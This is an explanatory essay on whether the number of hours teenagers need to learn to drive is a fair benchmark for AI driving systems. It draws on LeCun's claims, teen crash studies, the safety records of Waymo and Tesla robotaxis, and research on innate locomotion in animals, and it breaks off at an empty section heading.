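# Whether the way children and animals learn to move is a fair comparison for training AI to drive

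## The claim about teenage drivers and what it assumes

The teenage-driver comparison is an argument in artificial intelligence (AI) research about how much experience a learner needs. A teenager learns to drive in a few tens of hours of practice. Companies that build self-driving cars have worked on the same skill for well over a decade, with many millions of miles of real driving and billions of simulated ones. The argument is best known from Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and now chairs the company AMI Labs. LeCun takes the contrast as a sign that researchers have missed something basic about how people and animals learn. Critics answer that a teenager already has eyes and a sense of balance shaped by evolution, and has learned a great deal about how things move during sixteen years of childhood. The dispute extends beyond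 cars because researchers make similar comparisons for walking, handling objects and language.

### LeCun's figures

LeCun's estimate of how long people take to learn to drive has varied. In *Architects of Intelligence*, a 2018 book of interviews, LeCun said people learn in 15 hours "without crashing into anything", while a car using the trial-and-error methods of the day would drive off cliffs 10,000 times before it learned not to. LeCun gave the fullest version of the comparison in *Learning From Observation*, around the start of 2020, writing that people learn to drive "fairly safely" in 20 hours, while systems that copy human drivers take hundreds of thousands of hours and systems that learn by trial and error take millions. In *Self-Supervised Learning & World Models*, for a robotics conference later that year, LeCun (2020) put the figure at 30 hours, for either driving a car or landing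 an aeroplane.

By February 2022 the figure for human learners was back to about 20 hours. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) compared this with "millions or billions of pieces of labeled training data" and millions of trials in virtual environments, which still left machines driving less reliably than people. A lecture slide by LeCun (2024) repeated the 20 hours but no longer gave a number of hours for machines, noting only that "unlimited Level-5" driving did not exist. Level 5, the top of the industry's automation scale, means that a car can drive itself anywhere a person could.

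LeCun repeated the claim on 19 February 2026 at the India AI Impact Summit, as Gairola (2026) reported in *Yann LeCun Says LLMs Are 'Incredibly' Useful*. French Tech Journal's *Yann LeCun pushes back on AGI hype at India AI Summit* quotes him as saying "we don't even have self-driving cars", and certainly none that can teach themselves to drive in the 20 hours a 17-year-old needs. In Seoul that October, he put the figure at a few hours, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026).

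Whether a person needs 10 hours or 30 makes little difference, because even the lowest figures from the turn of 2020 put the gap between person and machine at about ten thousand to one for copying and a hundred thousand to one for trial and error. The machine's side of the comparison is less certain, since it has been given in crashes, hours, labelled images and simulated trials, which do not convert into one another. The claim was at first about how quickly machines learn to drive, and later became that they have not learned at all. Taken literally, the statement that self-driving cars do not exist is wrong. Waymo's taxis carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, and *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, puts their total at about 200 million miles on public roads. Narrower statements hold up better, because Waymo's cars work only within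 chosen areas, which falls short of Level 5, and no car has taught itself to drive in 20 hours in the way LeCun means.

### How a machine learns to drive

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In a driving system, the input is data from cameras and other sensors, and the output is either a steering angle and pedal pressure or a short path for the car to follow. A network that starts from scratch has random parameters, so it drives randomly. Training makes a long series of small changes to the parameters, each meant to slightly reduce some measure of error.

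In imitation learning, that measure comes from human drivers. Engineers repeatedly record what a driver saw (x) and what the driver then did (a). They then search for the parameters θ that bring the network's output, f(x; θ), as close as possible to a on average across all the recordings. This means they don't have to write rules for situations such as roundabouts. But competent drivers seldom end up halfway across the centre line, so the recordings contain few examples of anyone getting back from there, and a car that drifts slightly off course can soon reach positions for which it has no example to copy.

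Reinforcement learning trains a system without recordings of a driver. The system tries something and receives a score, and training makes the actions that led to good scores more likely. LeCun usually illustrates this with a road beside a cliff. Early in 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman, in the episode *Yann LeCun*, that a system with no prior knowledge of the world would drive off the cliff thousands of times before it figured out that this was a bad idea, thousands more before it learned how to avoid it, and millions more before it could avoid it in every situation.

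LeCun argues that each attempt teaches the system too little, because the score is a single number that arrives only occasionally. Labelled photographs provide somewhat more information. A label that picks out one of 1,000 categories carries just under 10 bits (log₂ 1,000 ≈ 9.97). When a system predicts the next stretch of a video, it can check its prediction against every frame, so a single clip provides vastly more information than a label. Researchers call this self-supervised learning because the correct answers come from the data itself. They hide part of the material, and the network fills it in and compares its answer with the original.

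No company can send real cars over cliffs, so most of the trial and error happens in simulation. According to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, Waymo trains its driving system on billions of miles in a simulator that generates matching camera and laser-scanner readings, and Tesla trains its system in a simulator that it built from its customers' video. Both simulators are world models, which are learned simulators that predict what will happen next. Meta AI lists two jobs for a world model, estimating what the senses have missed and predicting plausible futures, including those that would follow from different actions. Human drivers also use a world model, for example when they slow at a junction in case the other car ignores the stop sign.

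LeCun proposes that machines should first learn a world model, largely by watching, and learn particular tasks afterwards. Choromanska (2026) tried this on driving in *AD-E2E-JEPA*, using a type of design that LeCun has championed. The model's goal was the view the car should end up with. It predicted where each of 256 candidate paths would lead and used those predictions to choose one. Without any training in driving decisions, it ended within 4.0 metres of goals that lay 20 metres away on average, or within 2.8 metres when it had 8,192 paths to choose from. Four metres is more than the width of a traffic lane, so the model is not yet precise enough to drive. But using part of the same system as the starting point for imitation learning raised the score on a driving benchmark from 80.2 to 85.4. This is called pretraining, which means training a network on broad material before training it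 on the task of interest. The result supports LeCun's general idea, but a better score doesn't show that the system needs fewer training examples.

### Three terms

A *prior* is whatever a learner has before a task begins that makes some solutions easier to find than others. For example, the person on the cliff road knows that heavy things fall and that turning the wheel right takes the car right, so they can rule out a right turn toward the drop without trying it. A prior can come from genes, childhood experience or pretraining.

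*Sample efficiency* is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. If one pupil passes a driving test after 20 hours of practice and another takes 60, the first was three times as sample-efficient, provided they took the same test. The teenager's 20 hours measure marginal sample efficiency, the extra experience needed to learn one new task. Total sample efficiency counts all the experience the learner has ever had. In Fridman's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, a 2024 conversation, LeCun estimated that a four-year-old has already been awake for 16,000 hours.

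*Generalisation* means performing well in situations that differ from those met during learning. Meta AI gives the example of a teenager who has never driven on snow but knows that it is slippery, and so should slow down. Quick learning and good generalisation need not go together. A learner that memorised a single route in an hour would be very sample-efficient on that route but unable to drive on other streets.

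### The argument, step by step

LeCun usually makes the point in a sentence or two. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. People become competent drivers after some tens of hours of practice.
2. Machines need vastly more experience to learn to drive.
3. The two figures share the same end point, the same starting point and the same unit of experience.
4. A gap that remains when all of that matches reflects the method of learning.

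Conclusion: brains learn by a better method than the one machines use.

The first two premises are matters of fact, though much depends on how "competent" is defined. Most of the disagreement is over the third. A newly licensed driver and a driverless taxi service may not have reached the same end point. Hours also look like a doubtful unit of comparison, because an hour on the road with an instructor talking is a different sort of experience from an hour of somebody else's recorded driving.

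LeCun does not really defend the assumption about the starting point. When critics object that humans draw on background knowledge, he told Fridman, "they're right", and the big question is how people acquired it. He thinks babies pick it up in their first months, mostly by observation, before they can do much. So if humans do have a superior method of learning, it belongs more to infancy than to the driving lessons, and learning to drive in 20 hours is only a result of it.

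Steven Byrnes, an AI researcher, has restated the argument to avoid the mismatch. In a comment on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, he agreed that comparing 30 hours of practice with Waymo's data is "apples-and-oranges". But he argued that nobody can take a general learning algorithm, give it the equivalent of 18 years of roaming virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, then add 30 hours in a real car and get a driver as good as a human. If anyone could, he said, it would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done. This version is harder to dismiss because it allows the machine the equivalent of a childhood's learning before it starts to drive. However, it doesn't account for evolution, and the post's author replied that a network with enough capacity might not fit in a car's computer.

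That reply bears on the fourth premise, which gets less attention than it should. Two learners with the same experience and the same learning rule could still differ because one is much larger, or because its wiring suited the task from the start.

Besides LeCun, Ilya Sutskever and Dwarkesh Patel make the comparison most strongly. Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, argues that people also learn quickly and robustly in fields such as mathematics and coding, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared them. Patel, a podcaster, argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that a gap of at least a thousandfold remains even after counting the teenager's sixteen years.

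The neuroscientist Anthony Zador has argued that much of animals' behaviour comes from wiring set by their genes, and less from learning than AI researchers tend to suppose. In remarks Willison quoted in October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, who once led Tesla's work on AI for driving, was reluctant to take brains as a guide because they came from evolution, a process nobody is running on machines. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* attributes most of the difference in how much data humans and AI need to learn to unequal starting points, network size and other factors that don't require an undiscovered algorithm.

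### Fair for what purpose?

Some of these people are answering different questions, and a comparison that is fair for one of them can be useless for another.

If the question is only whether such quick learning is possible, the learners don't need to be alike. Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that the way people learn is "a proof that it can be done". This seems right, since a single teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours shows that a physical system can do it. It does not follow that a machine could do so without something equivalent to the teenager's inheritance and upbringing, or on hardware anyone could afford. Sutskever also acknowledged that neurons may do more computing than people think, which would make the feat harder to copy.

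A comparison can show whether the brain has the better learning algorithm only if the third premise holds in full. An experimenter would have to give both learners the same prior and the same experience, judge them by the same test, and ideally match them for size. Leaving out the teenager's childhood makes the brain's method look better than it is. But a driving system may also rest on a network pretrained on a large share of the internet's pictures and text, and leaving that out overstates how well the machine learns.

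A third question is how much data an engineer needs to collect. The answer depends on the method and the starting point actually available, and hardly at all on whether the comparison is fair in this sense. The human figure would predict the amount only if the engineer could also supply everything else a human learner starts with. The engineer may not need to match that figure anyway. Although Patel insists on the gap, he points out that a company can train a model very inefficiently and still profit, because it spreads the cost over billions of uses. He was writing about office work, but the same arithmetic applies to cars. If a million hours of practice are copied to 100,000 cars, that comes to 10 hours per car, half the 20 hours LeCun allows the teenager.

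## What counts as having learned to drive

To compare LeCun's 20 hours of practice with a machine's training, we need to know how well a person drives after those 20 hours. Road-safety researchers have measured this fairly closely, and new drivers are much more likely to crash than experienced ones. The best driverless taxis crash less often than the average driver, though only in the cities where they operate.

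### Practice with an adult in the car

Between 2011 and 2014, researchers at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute fitted four cameras to the cars of teenagers who were learning to drive, and kept recording through their first year of driving alone. *Outcomes of Variability in Teen Driving Experience and Exposure* (National Academies, 2025) analyses 82 of these teenagers, split into two equal groups by hours of practice. The lower half had practised for 17 hours on average and the upper half for 52.7. Virginia requires 45 hours, 10 of them at night, which means many of the teenagers got their licences with less practice than the law requires. LeCun's figure of 20 hours is therefore realistic for a teenager at the low end.

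Most of the practice was easy driving. Between 86% and 90% of trips followed routes the teenager already knew, and about four-fifths of the driving time was on ordinary streets rather than fast roads. Teenagers in the lower half averaged 2.5 hours on fast roads and 1.9 hours in the dark. An adult was nearly always in the car. In the lower half, the teenagers drove unaccompanied for only 24 of their 698 hours.

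A parent in the passenger seat does some of the work of driving by picking the route, looking out for hazards and telling the learner to slow down. One half of the learners had three times as much practice as the other, but both halves had similar rates of crashes and near-crashes while they held learner's permits. This suggests that the supervising adult contributed more to the low rates than the learners' skill did.

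### The first year alone

In 2018, Pnina Gershon and colleagues used recordings from the same Virginia project to compare each teenager's last three months with a permit with their first three months of driving alone. The rate of crashes and near-crashes (incidents in which somebody has to brake or swerve hard to avoid a collision) rose eightfold. Getting a licence doesn't make anyone a less skilled driver, so the lower rate during the permit period reflects how safely a teenager and a parent drove together.

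In Virginia Tech's *New study*, teenagers who had practised more went on to have 12 crashes and near-crashes per 1,000 hours of driving, while those who had practised less had 17.

It is harder to say how much of the difference the practice caused. The researchers did not assign teenagers to practise more or less, and the two halves differed in other ways. In the first six months after licensing, teenagers with more practice had an adult along on about 10% of their trips, against 5% for the others, and incident rates were lowest with an adult in the car. They also continued to drive more hours, so they gained experience faster while the researchers were counting incidents. Families that find time for 50 hours of practice may also be more careful. The statistical model left out differences between individual drivers. With only 185 crashes and near-crashes in the whole data set, a few accident-prone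 teenagers could account for much of the gap, and the result would then be less certain than the model indicates.

The pattern also did not hold for everyone. It was strongest among girls, while boys who had practised more had a higher rate than boys who had practised less, both with a permit and in their first six months of driving alone. The National Academies analysis also included 55 teenagers from another project, which had recorded them only after they got their licences. Those who drove the most in their early months had fewer incidents per hour at first but more later. It is reasonable to believe from this evidence that practice helps, but the 30% difference is a poor guide to how much.

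Crash rates also reflect both what drivers can do and what they choose to do. The Virginia teenagers' odds of speeding were 3.5 times higher in their first six months of driving alone than with a permit, and they were speeding nearly a third of the time. A teenager who takes a bend too fast to impress a friend may know how to take it slowly. LeCun's claim is about ability, so an argument that uses crash figures to show that teenagers haven't really learned to drive in 20 hours needs to account for the risks they choose to take.

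A good deal of new drivers' risk comes from missing skill. *Why do drivers become safer over the first three months of driving?* (Day, Thompson and colleagues, 2018) interviewed 13 new drivers in the north of England roughly one, two and three months after they passed the test. At first most had trouble with gears, steering or their position on the road. Some didn't know where to look at junctions, and several felt that controlling the car left them too little attention for what was happening outside it. Many kept to roads they knew. Seven found that changing cars set them back. After about two months all of them said they could handle the car without thinking about it, and some had begun to anticipate what other drivers would do. They were also driving faster and leaving smaller gaps.

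Thirteen people's accounts of their own driving are weak evidence, especially since none of them had crashed. But the accounts fit the earlier research summarized by Day and colleagues, in which crash risk falls steeply over the first months of driving alone, whatever the driver's age at licensing. In the Virginia data, the rate fell only slightly from the first six months to the second, but periods that long can't show an improvement that comes mostly in the first few weeks.

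New drivers crash much more often than experienced ones. Brian Tefft of the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety calculated American crash rates by age for 2014 and 2015. Drivers aged 16 and 17 had about 14 police-reported crashes per million miles, compared with about 7 for drivers aged 18 and 19 and about 3 for drivers in their forties. Some of this difference is due to youth and the rest to inexperience, but crash rates by age are not enough to separate the two.

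After twenty hours of practice, a teenager can drive familiar roads with an adult beside them but is still much less safe than an experienced driver. Teenagers keep learning after that, though no one calls it practice. The Virginia teenagers drove a combined total of nearly 110,000 miles with permits and 380,000 in the following year. If their speeds were similar in both periods, they had driven about 150 hours each by the end of that year. An adult who drives for an hour a day reaches 3,650 hours in ten years.

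### Machines that learned in minutes

Machines can also learn to drive very quickly if the task is small enough. In 2018 Wayve, a start-up in Cambridge, England, taught a real car to follow a lane in about 20 minutes, an experiment Alex Kendall and colleagues described in *Learning to Drive in a Day*. A neural network chose the steering and speed using images from one forward-facing camera. A safety driver took over whenever the car began to leave its lane, and the system's score depended on how far the car had driven by then. After a handful of attempts, it could drive a 250-metre stretch of quiet road by itself.

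The car learned this by reinforcement learning, with a person there to stop it, so it never crashed. It took a sixtieth of the time LeCun's teenager needs. That doesn't prove the car had a better learning method than a human, because following an empty lane, with no junctions, signs, pedestrians or other traffic, is a small part of driving.

A 2021 system from Boston University handled more of the task, though only in simulation. Jimuyang Zhang and Eshed Ohn-Bar, who described it in *Learning by Watching*, trained it on between ten minutes and an hour of driving data. Ordinary imitation learning uses only the actions of the driver whose car records the data. Their system also learned from the other cars in view. It estimated what the road looked like from each car's position and what that car's driver had done, then used this as another example to copy. The system completed 92% of its trips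 on a standard test in a simulated town when trained on 30 minutes of data, and 82% when trained on ten.

The ten-minute figure is a little misleading, because a recording with five other cars in view can supply several drivers' worth of examples. More importantly, a learner who failed to complete nearly one trip in five would not be ready for a driving test, let alone for driving a taxi. But the experiment shows that a machine can learn routine driving from a small amount of data, at least in a simulator.

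Getting experience of emergencies after that takes far more driving, because they are rare. A learner practises lane-keeping and braking every minute, but might see a child run out from behind a van once in many thousands of miles. If a system needs several examples of each kind of emergency, and each kind turns up once in 100,000 miles, it needs several hundred thousand miles of driving to collect them, or a simulator that can generate them. People seem to cope with many emergencies they have never met before, and this ability is a better candidate for a real human advantage than learning to drive in 20 hours. For a machine, at least, the amount of experience needed depends enormously on the standard it has to reach, from 20 minutes to many millions of miles.

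### The safety record of driverless taxis

Waymo's cars are at Level 4, one step below Level 5, because they need no human driver but work only under set conditions. According to Waymo, they had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same places:

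| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

These figures include crashes that were somebody else's fault. Waymo's advantage over human drivers is smallest where its cars have the least control over the outcome. Rear-end crashes make up about half of its injury crashes and were 48% less common than for human drivers, compared with 96% for injury crashes between vehicles at intersections.

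To estimate the human crash rate, Waymo uses police crash records and official mileage estimates. It leaves out freeways, counts only passenger vehicles, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes, because federal researchers estimate that people do not report 32% of them. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's would still be about 74% lower.

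Waymo's researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed papers. The latest one the company lists, by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues in 2025, covered 56.7 million miles. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* reports an 85% reduction in suspected serious injuries. But Waymo's papers are about its own cars, so outside checks count for more.

The best of these checks comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) uses the crash reports that companies with Level 4 cars had to file with the federal government between July 2021 and December 2024. Companies had to report even parking scrapes, which most people would never mention to the police, so the researchers read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported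 the incident. Only 22% of the 736 incidents met that standard. After this filtering, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75% lower.

The researchers had to use their own judgement to sort the reports, but they counted every "maybe" against Waymo. Their results also make it hard to argue that the cars avoid blame by driving in a way that causes other people to crash. In two-vehicle collisions, Waymo's cars rear-ended another vehicle twice, and other drivers rear-ended a Waymo 13 times. Per mile, Waymo's cars were rear-ended 40% less often than human drivers are, but with so few crashes that difference could be chance.

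Driverless cars can travel empty, which makes their injury figures look better because there is nobody inside to hurt. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the crashes they studied were empty. Six of those 31 crashes involved an injury or an unknown level of harm, compared with 15 of the 33 with people aboard. If all 64 cars had carried passengers and the higher rate had applied to all of them, there would have been about 29 such crashes instead of 21. Waymo's rate would still have been about two-thirds below the human one.

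Other limits bear more on what the cars have learned. The record covers city streets but not freeways, in cities that get almost no snow. The human benchmark includes people who were drunk, distracted or half asleep, so it doesn't show how well a sober, attentive person can drive. Waymo's staff can also advise a car remotely when it is unsure what to do. The results also come from only one company. Cruise, General Motors' driverless service, stopped running without drivers in October 2023, the same month one of its cars dragged a pedestrian who had been hit by another vehicle. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, said the cars were safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", which seems fair.

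Austin was the only city in the institute's study where Waymo did not do better than human drivers, with 3.6 crashes per million miles against their 3.48. Waymo's rate was based on two crashes. By June 2026 its cars had driven 21 million miles there, and by the company's count their rate of injury crashes was 84% below that of human drivers.

### Tesla's shorter record

Tesla's service has much less of a track record. It began as a small pilot in Austin in June 2025 and by July 2026 had expanded to only a handful of other cities in Texas and Florida, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Tesla’s once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (2026). By December it ran in eight cities across the two states, according to 新浪汽车's *特斯拉股东大会* (2026), a report on the company's shareholder meeting.

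It is unclear how far Tesla's cars have driven without supervision. In early September Tesla announced a total of 1 million unsupervised miles (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*). On 2 December it announced 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari noted in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla had not said whether this included supervised driving or testing before paid rides began. The total probably did, because otherwise the cars would have driven nine times as far in three months as in all the time before.

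Tesla's safety report, as 新浪汽车 summarises it, lists no injuries and no airbag deployments between 22 January and 18 October 2026. That is encouraging, but how encouraging depends on the mileage, which Tesla hasn't made clear. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have 1.61 airbag crashes per million miles. If crashes happen independently, the chance of average drivers having none in a million miles is e^(−1.61), or about 20%. Over 10 million miles the expected number would be 16, and the chance of none would be about one in ten million. The injury figure is more informative even at the shorter distance, because average drivers would have only about a 2% chance of driving a million miles without an injury crash.

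Other evidence is less favourable. Early in 2026 CBS News reported five crashes in December and January that damaged property but injured nobody, and two in July and October 2025 that caused minor injuries. Both injury crashes came before the period in Tesla's report. Motorhead (2026), a blogger critical of the company, argued in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* that the latest federal data show robotaxi crashes rising faster than miles driven, and counted five interventions by remote operators. Elon Musk told shareholders in December that Tesla staff still move stuck cars remotely, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). A car that occasionally needs such help is more independent than a learner with a parent in the passenger seat, but it does not drive entirely alone.

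### Miles spent learning and miles spent proving it

Waymo considered its cars ready to drive alone before they drove the first of their 271.3 million driverless miles. Engineers can learn from those miles, but it would be a mistake to treat them as the cars' driving lessons. Much of their value for the safety argument is as evidence of how safely the cars drive.

Proof of this kind takes a great deal of driving. If a driver goes n miles without a crash, statisticians can say with 95% confidence only that the true crash rate is below about 3/n per mile. A driver would therefore have to go about 740,000 miles without a crash to show a rate below the 4.06 per million miles in the IIHS study. The Virginia teenagers drove about 4,600 miles each in their first year, so at that rate one of them would need about 160 years. To show the same for fatal crashes, a fleet would have to go about 136 million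 miles without one. Governments license teenagers without such evidence because they know how millions of earlier teenagers drove, but they had no such history for driverless cars.

The fairest comparison would use the amount of training a machine needed to drive about as safely as a newly licensed 17-year-old. That figure isn't in the safety records, which describe cars that were already safer. As early as 2017, two of the IIHS researchers found that cars from Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, had a crash rate 64% below that of human drivers, though the cars had test drivers aboard. Waymo's total experience therefore overstates what a machine needs to drive as safely as a teenager on the streets where it operates. Teenagers, however, can drive in a wider range of conditions. The day after passing the test, a teenager can drive in a strange town or on a snowy road,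 perhaps badly, and Waymo's record does not show that its cars could do the same.

A higher standard for having learned to drive adds to the human hours, which narrows the gap but does not close it. With 200,000 hours for a system that copies human drivers, LeCun's gap is 10,000 to one. It falls to about 1,300 to one against the 150 hours that a Virginia teenager had driven after a year alone, and to about 55 to one against ten years of driving for an hour a day. These ratios are rough, partly because the copying systems LeCun had in mind did not drive as well as an experienced person. But the choice of standard alone can change the ratio by a factor of nearly 200.

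| Learner | Driving experience | Task | Standard met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia teenagers who practised less | 17 hours on average | Mostly familiar roads with an adult present, then driving alone | Licensed; 17 crashes and near-crashes per 1,000 hours |
| Virginia teenagers who practised more | 52.7 hours on average | The same | Licensed; 12 crashes and near-crashes per 1,000 hours |
| American drivers in their forties | Usually decades | Everyday driving on all kinds of road | About 3 police-reported crashes per million miles |
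| Wayve's car, 2018 | About 20 minutes on a real road | Following a lane for 250 metres | Finished the stretch without the safety driver taking over |
| Boston University's system, 2021 | 10 or 30 minutes of simulated driving data | Trips through a simulated town | Completed 82% or 92% of trips |
| Waymo's cars, to June 2026 | Many millions of real miles and billions of simulated ones | Driverless taxi service in five urban areas; record excludes freeways | 82% fewer injury crashes than local human drivers |
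| Tesla's robotaxis, to December 2026 | Customers' video and simulated driving | Taxi service in eight cities, with some remote help | No injuries in the company's own report for January to October; unsupervised mileage unclear |

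## What animals can do at birth

A teenager who learns to drive with 20 hours of practice builds on existing abilities, some of which may have developed before birth. Such abilities are easiest to see in newborn animals, which have had almost no time to learn about the outside world. Some, such as foals, can run within hours. Human babies can't even hold up their heads, so applying evidence from foals to human drivers requires some care.

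### What "innate" means

A skill is *innate* if it develops without practice or instruction in that skill. People often use the word as though it also meant present at birth, inherited and typical of the species. These properties tend to occur together, but they don't have to. Puberty is unlearned and inherited, yet it starts a decade or so after birth. A baby harmed by its mother's drinking during pregnancy has a condition that is present at birth but neither learned nor inherited. Blood group B is inherited, but most people don't have it. People in every society cook, but they have to learn how. *Innateness*, a philosophical survey of the idea, points out that a trait can also be acquired without being learned, as cuts and scratches are.

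No human baby walks at birth, but the age at which children first walk is partly inherited. *Genome-wide association meta-analysis of age at onset of walking*, a study of more than 70,000 infants, linked it to genetic differences.

Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen founded ethology, a branch of animal research. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009), they at first counted a behaviour as innate if it had a constant form, was typical of the species, developed in isolated animals, and appeared fully formed in animals with no chance to practise it. Their main test was the deprivation experiment. A researcher might raise a songbird from the egg without letting it hear its own species. If it still sang the usual song the following spring, the song counted as innate.

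The American psychologist Daniel Lehrman published the best-known objection in 1953. He argued that a deprivation experiment shows only that the animal didn't need the particular experience the researcher removed. A bird that never hears another bird still hears itself, for example. Lehrman also thought that calling a behaviour innate discouraged people from finding out how it develops. According to Dhein's *In Defense of Instinct Concepts*, Lehrman objected that the word leads to bad inferences, such as assuming that experience can't alter a behaviour because it is widespread. By the 1960s Tinbergen had accepted the criticism of deprivation experiments.

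Dhein defends the concept of instinct by arguing that these objections apply less widely than they seem to. Neglecting development is a serious fault in a study of development, but less serious in a study of how an adult toad's nervous system makes it shoot out its tongue. And a researcher who finds one mark of instinct can treat the others as guesses to test. Both replies seem right, but the first doesn't help much with newborn animals, because whether a foal's running comes from evolution or from practice is a question about development, where Lehrman's objection is strongest.

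Lorenz gave a more useful reply in 1965, when he stopped calling whole behaviours innate and asked where the information in them came from. Calluses on a person's palms come from rubbing during that person's life. Ostriches are born with calluses at the pressure points on their legs, so the information about where those calluses should form must have come from their ancestors, through natural selection. A single skill can draw on both sources, and the degree to which it depends on experience can vary. For this reason Staddon, in *The Evolution, Development, and Modification of Behavior*, prefers the term *canalized* for traits that develop almost regardless of any particular experience. A four-chambered heart is strongly canalized, and competence in English is not canalized at all.

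### When mammals start to walk

A colt can walk within hours of birth (Zador, *A critique of pure learning*), and zebras and wildebeest can run within hours (*Regulation of Joint Tissues and Joint Function*). Other mammals start out helpless. Rat pups don't walk on their own for the first two weeks, and kittens walk imperfectly at 31 days and normally at about 44 (*Gait Transitions in Human Infants*). Human infants take about a year to walk.

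Adult brain mass closely predicts when a mammal starts to walk, if the time is counted from conception rather than birth. This weakens the impression that evolution gave the zebra a skill that humans have to learn. *A unifying model for timing of walking onset in humans* (Garwicz, Christensson and Psouni, 2009) compared 24 species from 11 orders of mammals. Adult brain mass alone accounted for 94% of the variation in the time from conception to walking, and a yes-or-no measure of limb anatomy accounted for another 3.8%. A model based on the other 23 species predicted almost perfectly when humans begin to walk, according to ENN's *Brain Size Predicts the Time it Takes Mammals to Walk* (2009).

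A zebra can walk about an hour after birth, while a human takes about a year. If we count from conception instead, the zebra walks at about 12 months, nearly all of them spent in the womb, and the human at about 21. A nine-month gap between animals with such different brains is much less striking than the gap between an hour and a year.

The 94% is a little less impressive than it sounds, because the sample ranged from rodents to humans. Across a range that wide, many things that increase with an animal's size would also correlate with slower development. Garwicz and colleagues treat a heavy brain as a sign that the nervous system takes a long time to develop; the weight itself does not delay walking. The human result is harder to explain away, though, because the model that predicted it was built without human data.

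Other research favours counting from conception. According to *Comparing Adult Hippocampal Neurogenesis Across Species*, sheep and elk are born later in the same sequence of brain development because their mothers carry them for longer, not because their walking circuits develop ahead of the rest of the brain. In mice, researchers have changed the date of birth. *Does Birth Trigger Cell Death in the Developing Brain?* reports that forebrain size depended on the days since conception, whether pups were born early or on time, with only a slight difference for late births.

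So a good part of the difference between a zebra and a human baby comes from when birth happens. Human babies may still need practice to walk at 12 months. They spend that year kicking, sitting up and falling over while their brains mature, and a comparison between species can't separate the effects of practice from those of brain maturation.

### A rhythm in the spinal cord

Animals have some of what they need for walking long before they walk. Networks of nerve cells in the spinal cord, called central pattern generators, produce the rhythm of stepping by activating the leg muscles in the right order. The brain has to switch these networks on, but the neuroscientist Sten Grillner explained in Science News' *Two feet or four, software is the same* that they hold all the information needed to time the muscles.

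The evidence for this comes from animals whose brains can no longer direct their legs. *Gait Transitions in Human Infants* describes kittens whose spinal cords were cut between 6 and 17 days after birth, before they could walk. They could still walk, trot and gallop. *Development of human locomotion* (Lacquaniti, Ivanenko and Zago, 2012) describes spinal cords that were removed from newborn rats and bathed in signalling chemicals, which produced bursts of activity like those of walking.

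Human newborns step too. If an adult holds a baby upright, tilted slightly forward, with its soles touching a surface, the baby makes marching movements and supports 30% to 40% of its own weight. Premature babies do this from about 30 weeks after conception. Babies born with anencephaly, who lack most of the brain, also do it, which suggests that the spinal cord and brainstem largely control these movements.

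The stepping usually disappears at about two months. *Stimulating the motor development of very premature infants* attributes this to fat, which makes the legs too heavy for the baby to lift. Babies of that age will step again when their legs are in water. Researchers used to think that the maturing brain suppressed the stepping and that walking later developed from something new. Lacquaniti and colleagues think that inhibition by the brain probably contributes as well.

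Dominici and colleagues tested whether the newborn pattern survives into adult walking in *Locomotor primitives in newborn babies and their development* (2011). They recorded electrical activity from 24 muscles in newborns aged two to seven days, toddlers taking their first unsupported steps, preschool children and adults. They then looked for a few patterns that all the muscles shared. If m(t) is one muscle's activity over the course of a step, the method approximates it as

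m(t) ≈ w₁p₁(t) + w₂p₂(t) + …

where each p is a shared pattern and each weight w sets how strongly that pattern drives the muscle.

The newborns had two patterns, one that helped hold up the body while the foot was on the ground and one that helped swing the leg forward. Toddlers had the same two, plus one timed to the foot's landing and one timed to its lifting off. Adults also had four, with shorter and better-timed bursts. Newborn rats had two patterns that correlated with the human newborns' at 0.94 and 0.98. Adult rats, cats, macaques and guinea fowl had four that closely resembled the toddlers'.

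The researchers suggest that all these animals inherited their stepping circuits from a common ancestor. That is plausible, but the correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. The newborn patterns are close to simple waves, and any two such waves of the same length will correlate strongly if their peaks nearly coincide. Newborns also kick, and *Distinct locomotor precursors in newborn babies* found that kicking involves as many patterns as adult movement, combined with different muscles from one kick to the next.

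Babies are born with the rhythm of walking but very little else that walking requires. They hardly push forwards or backwards against the ground, and they can't balance.

### Karpathy's zebra

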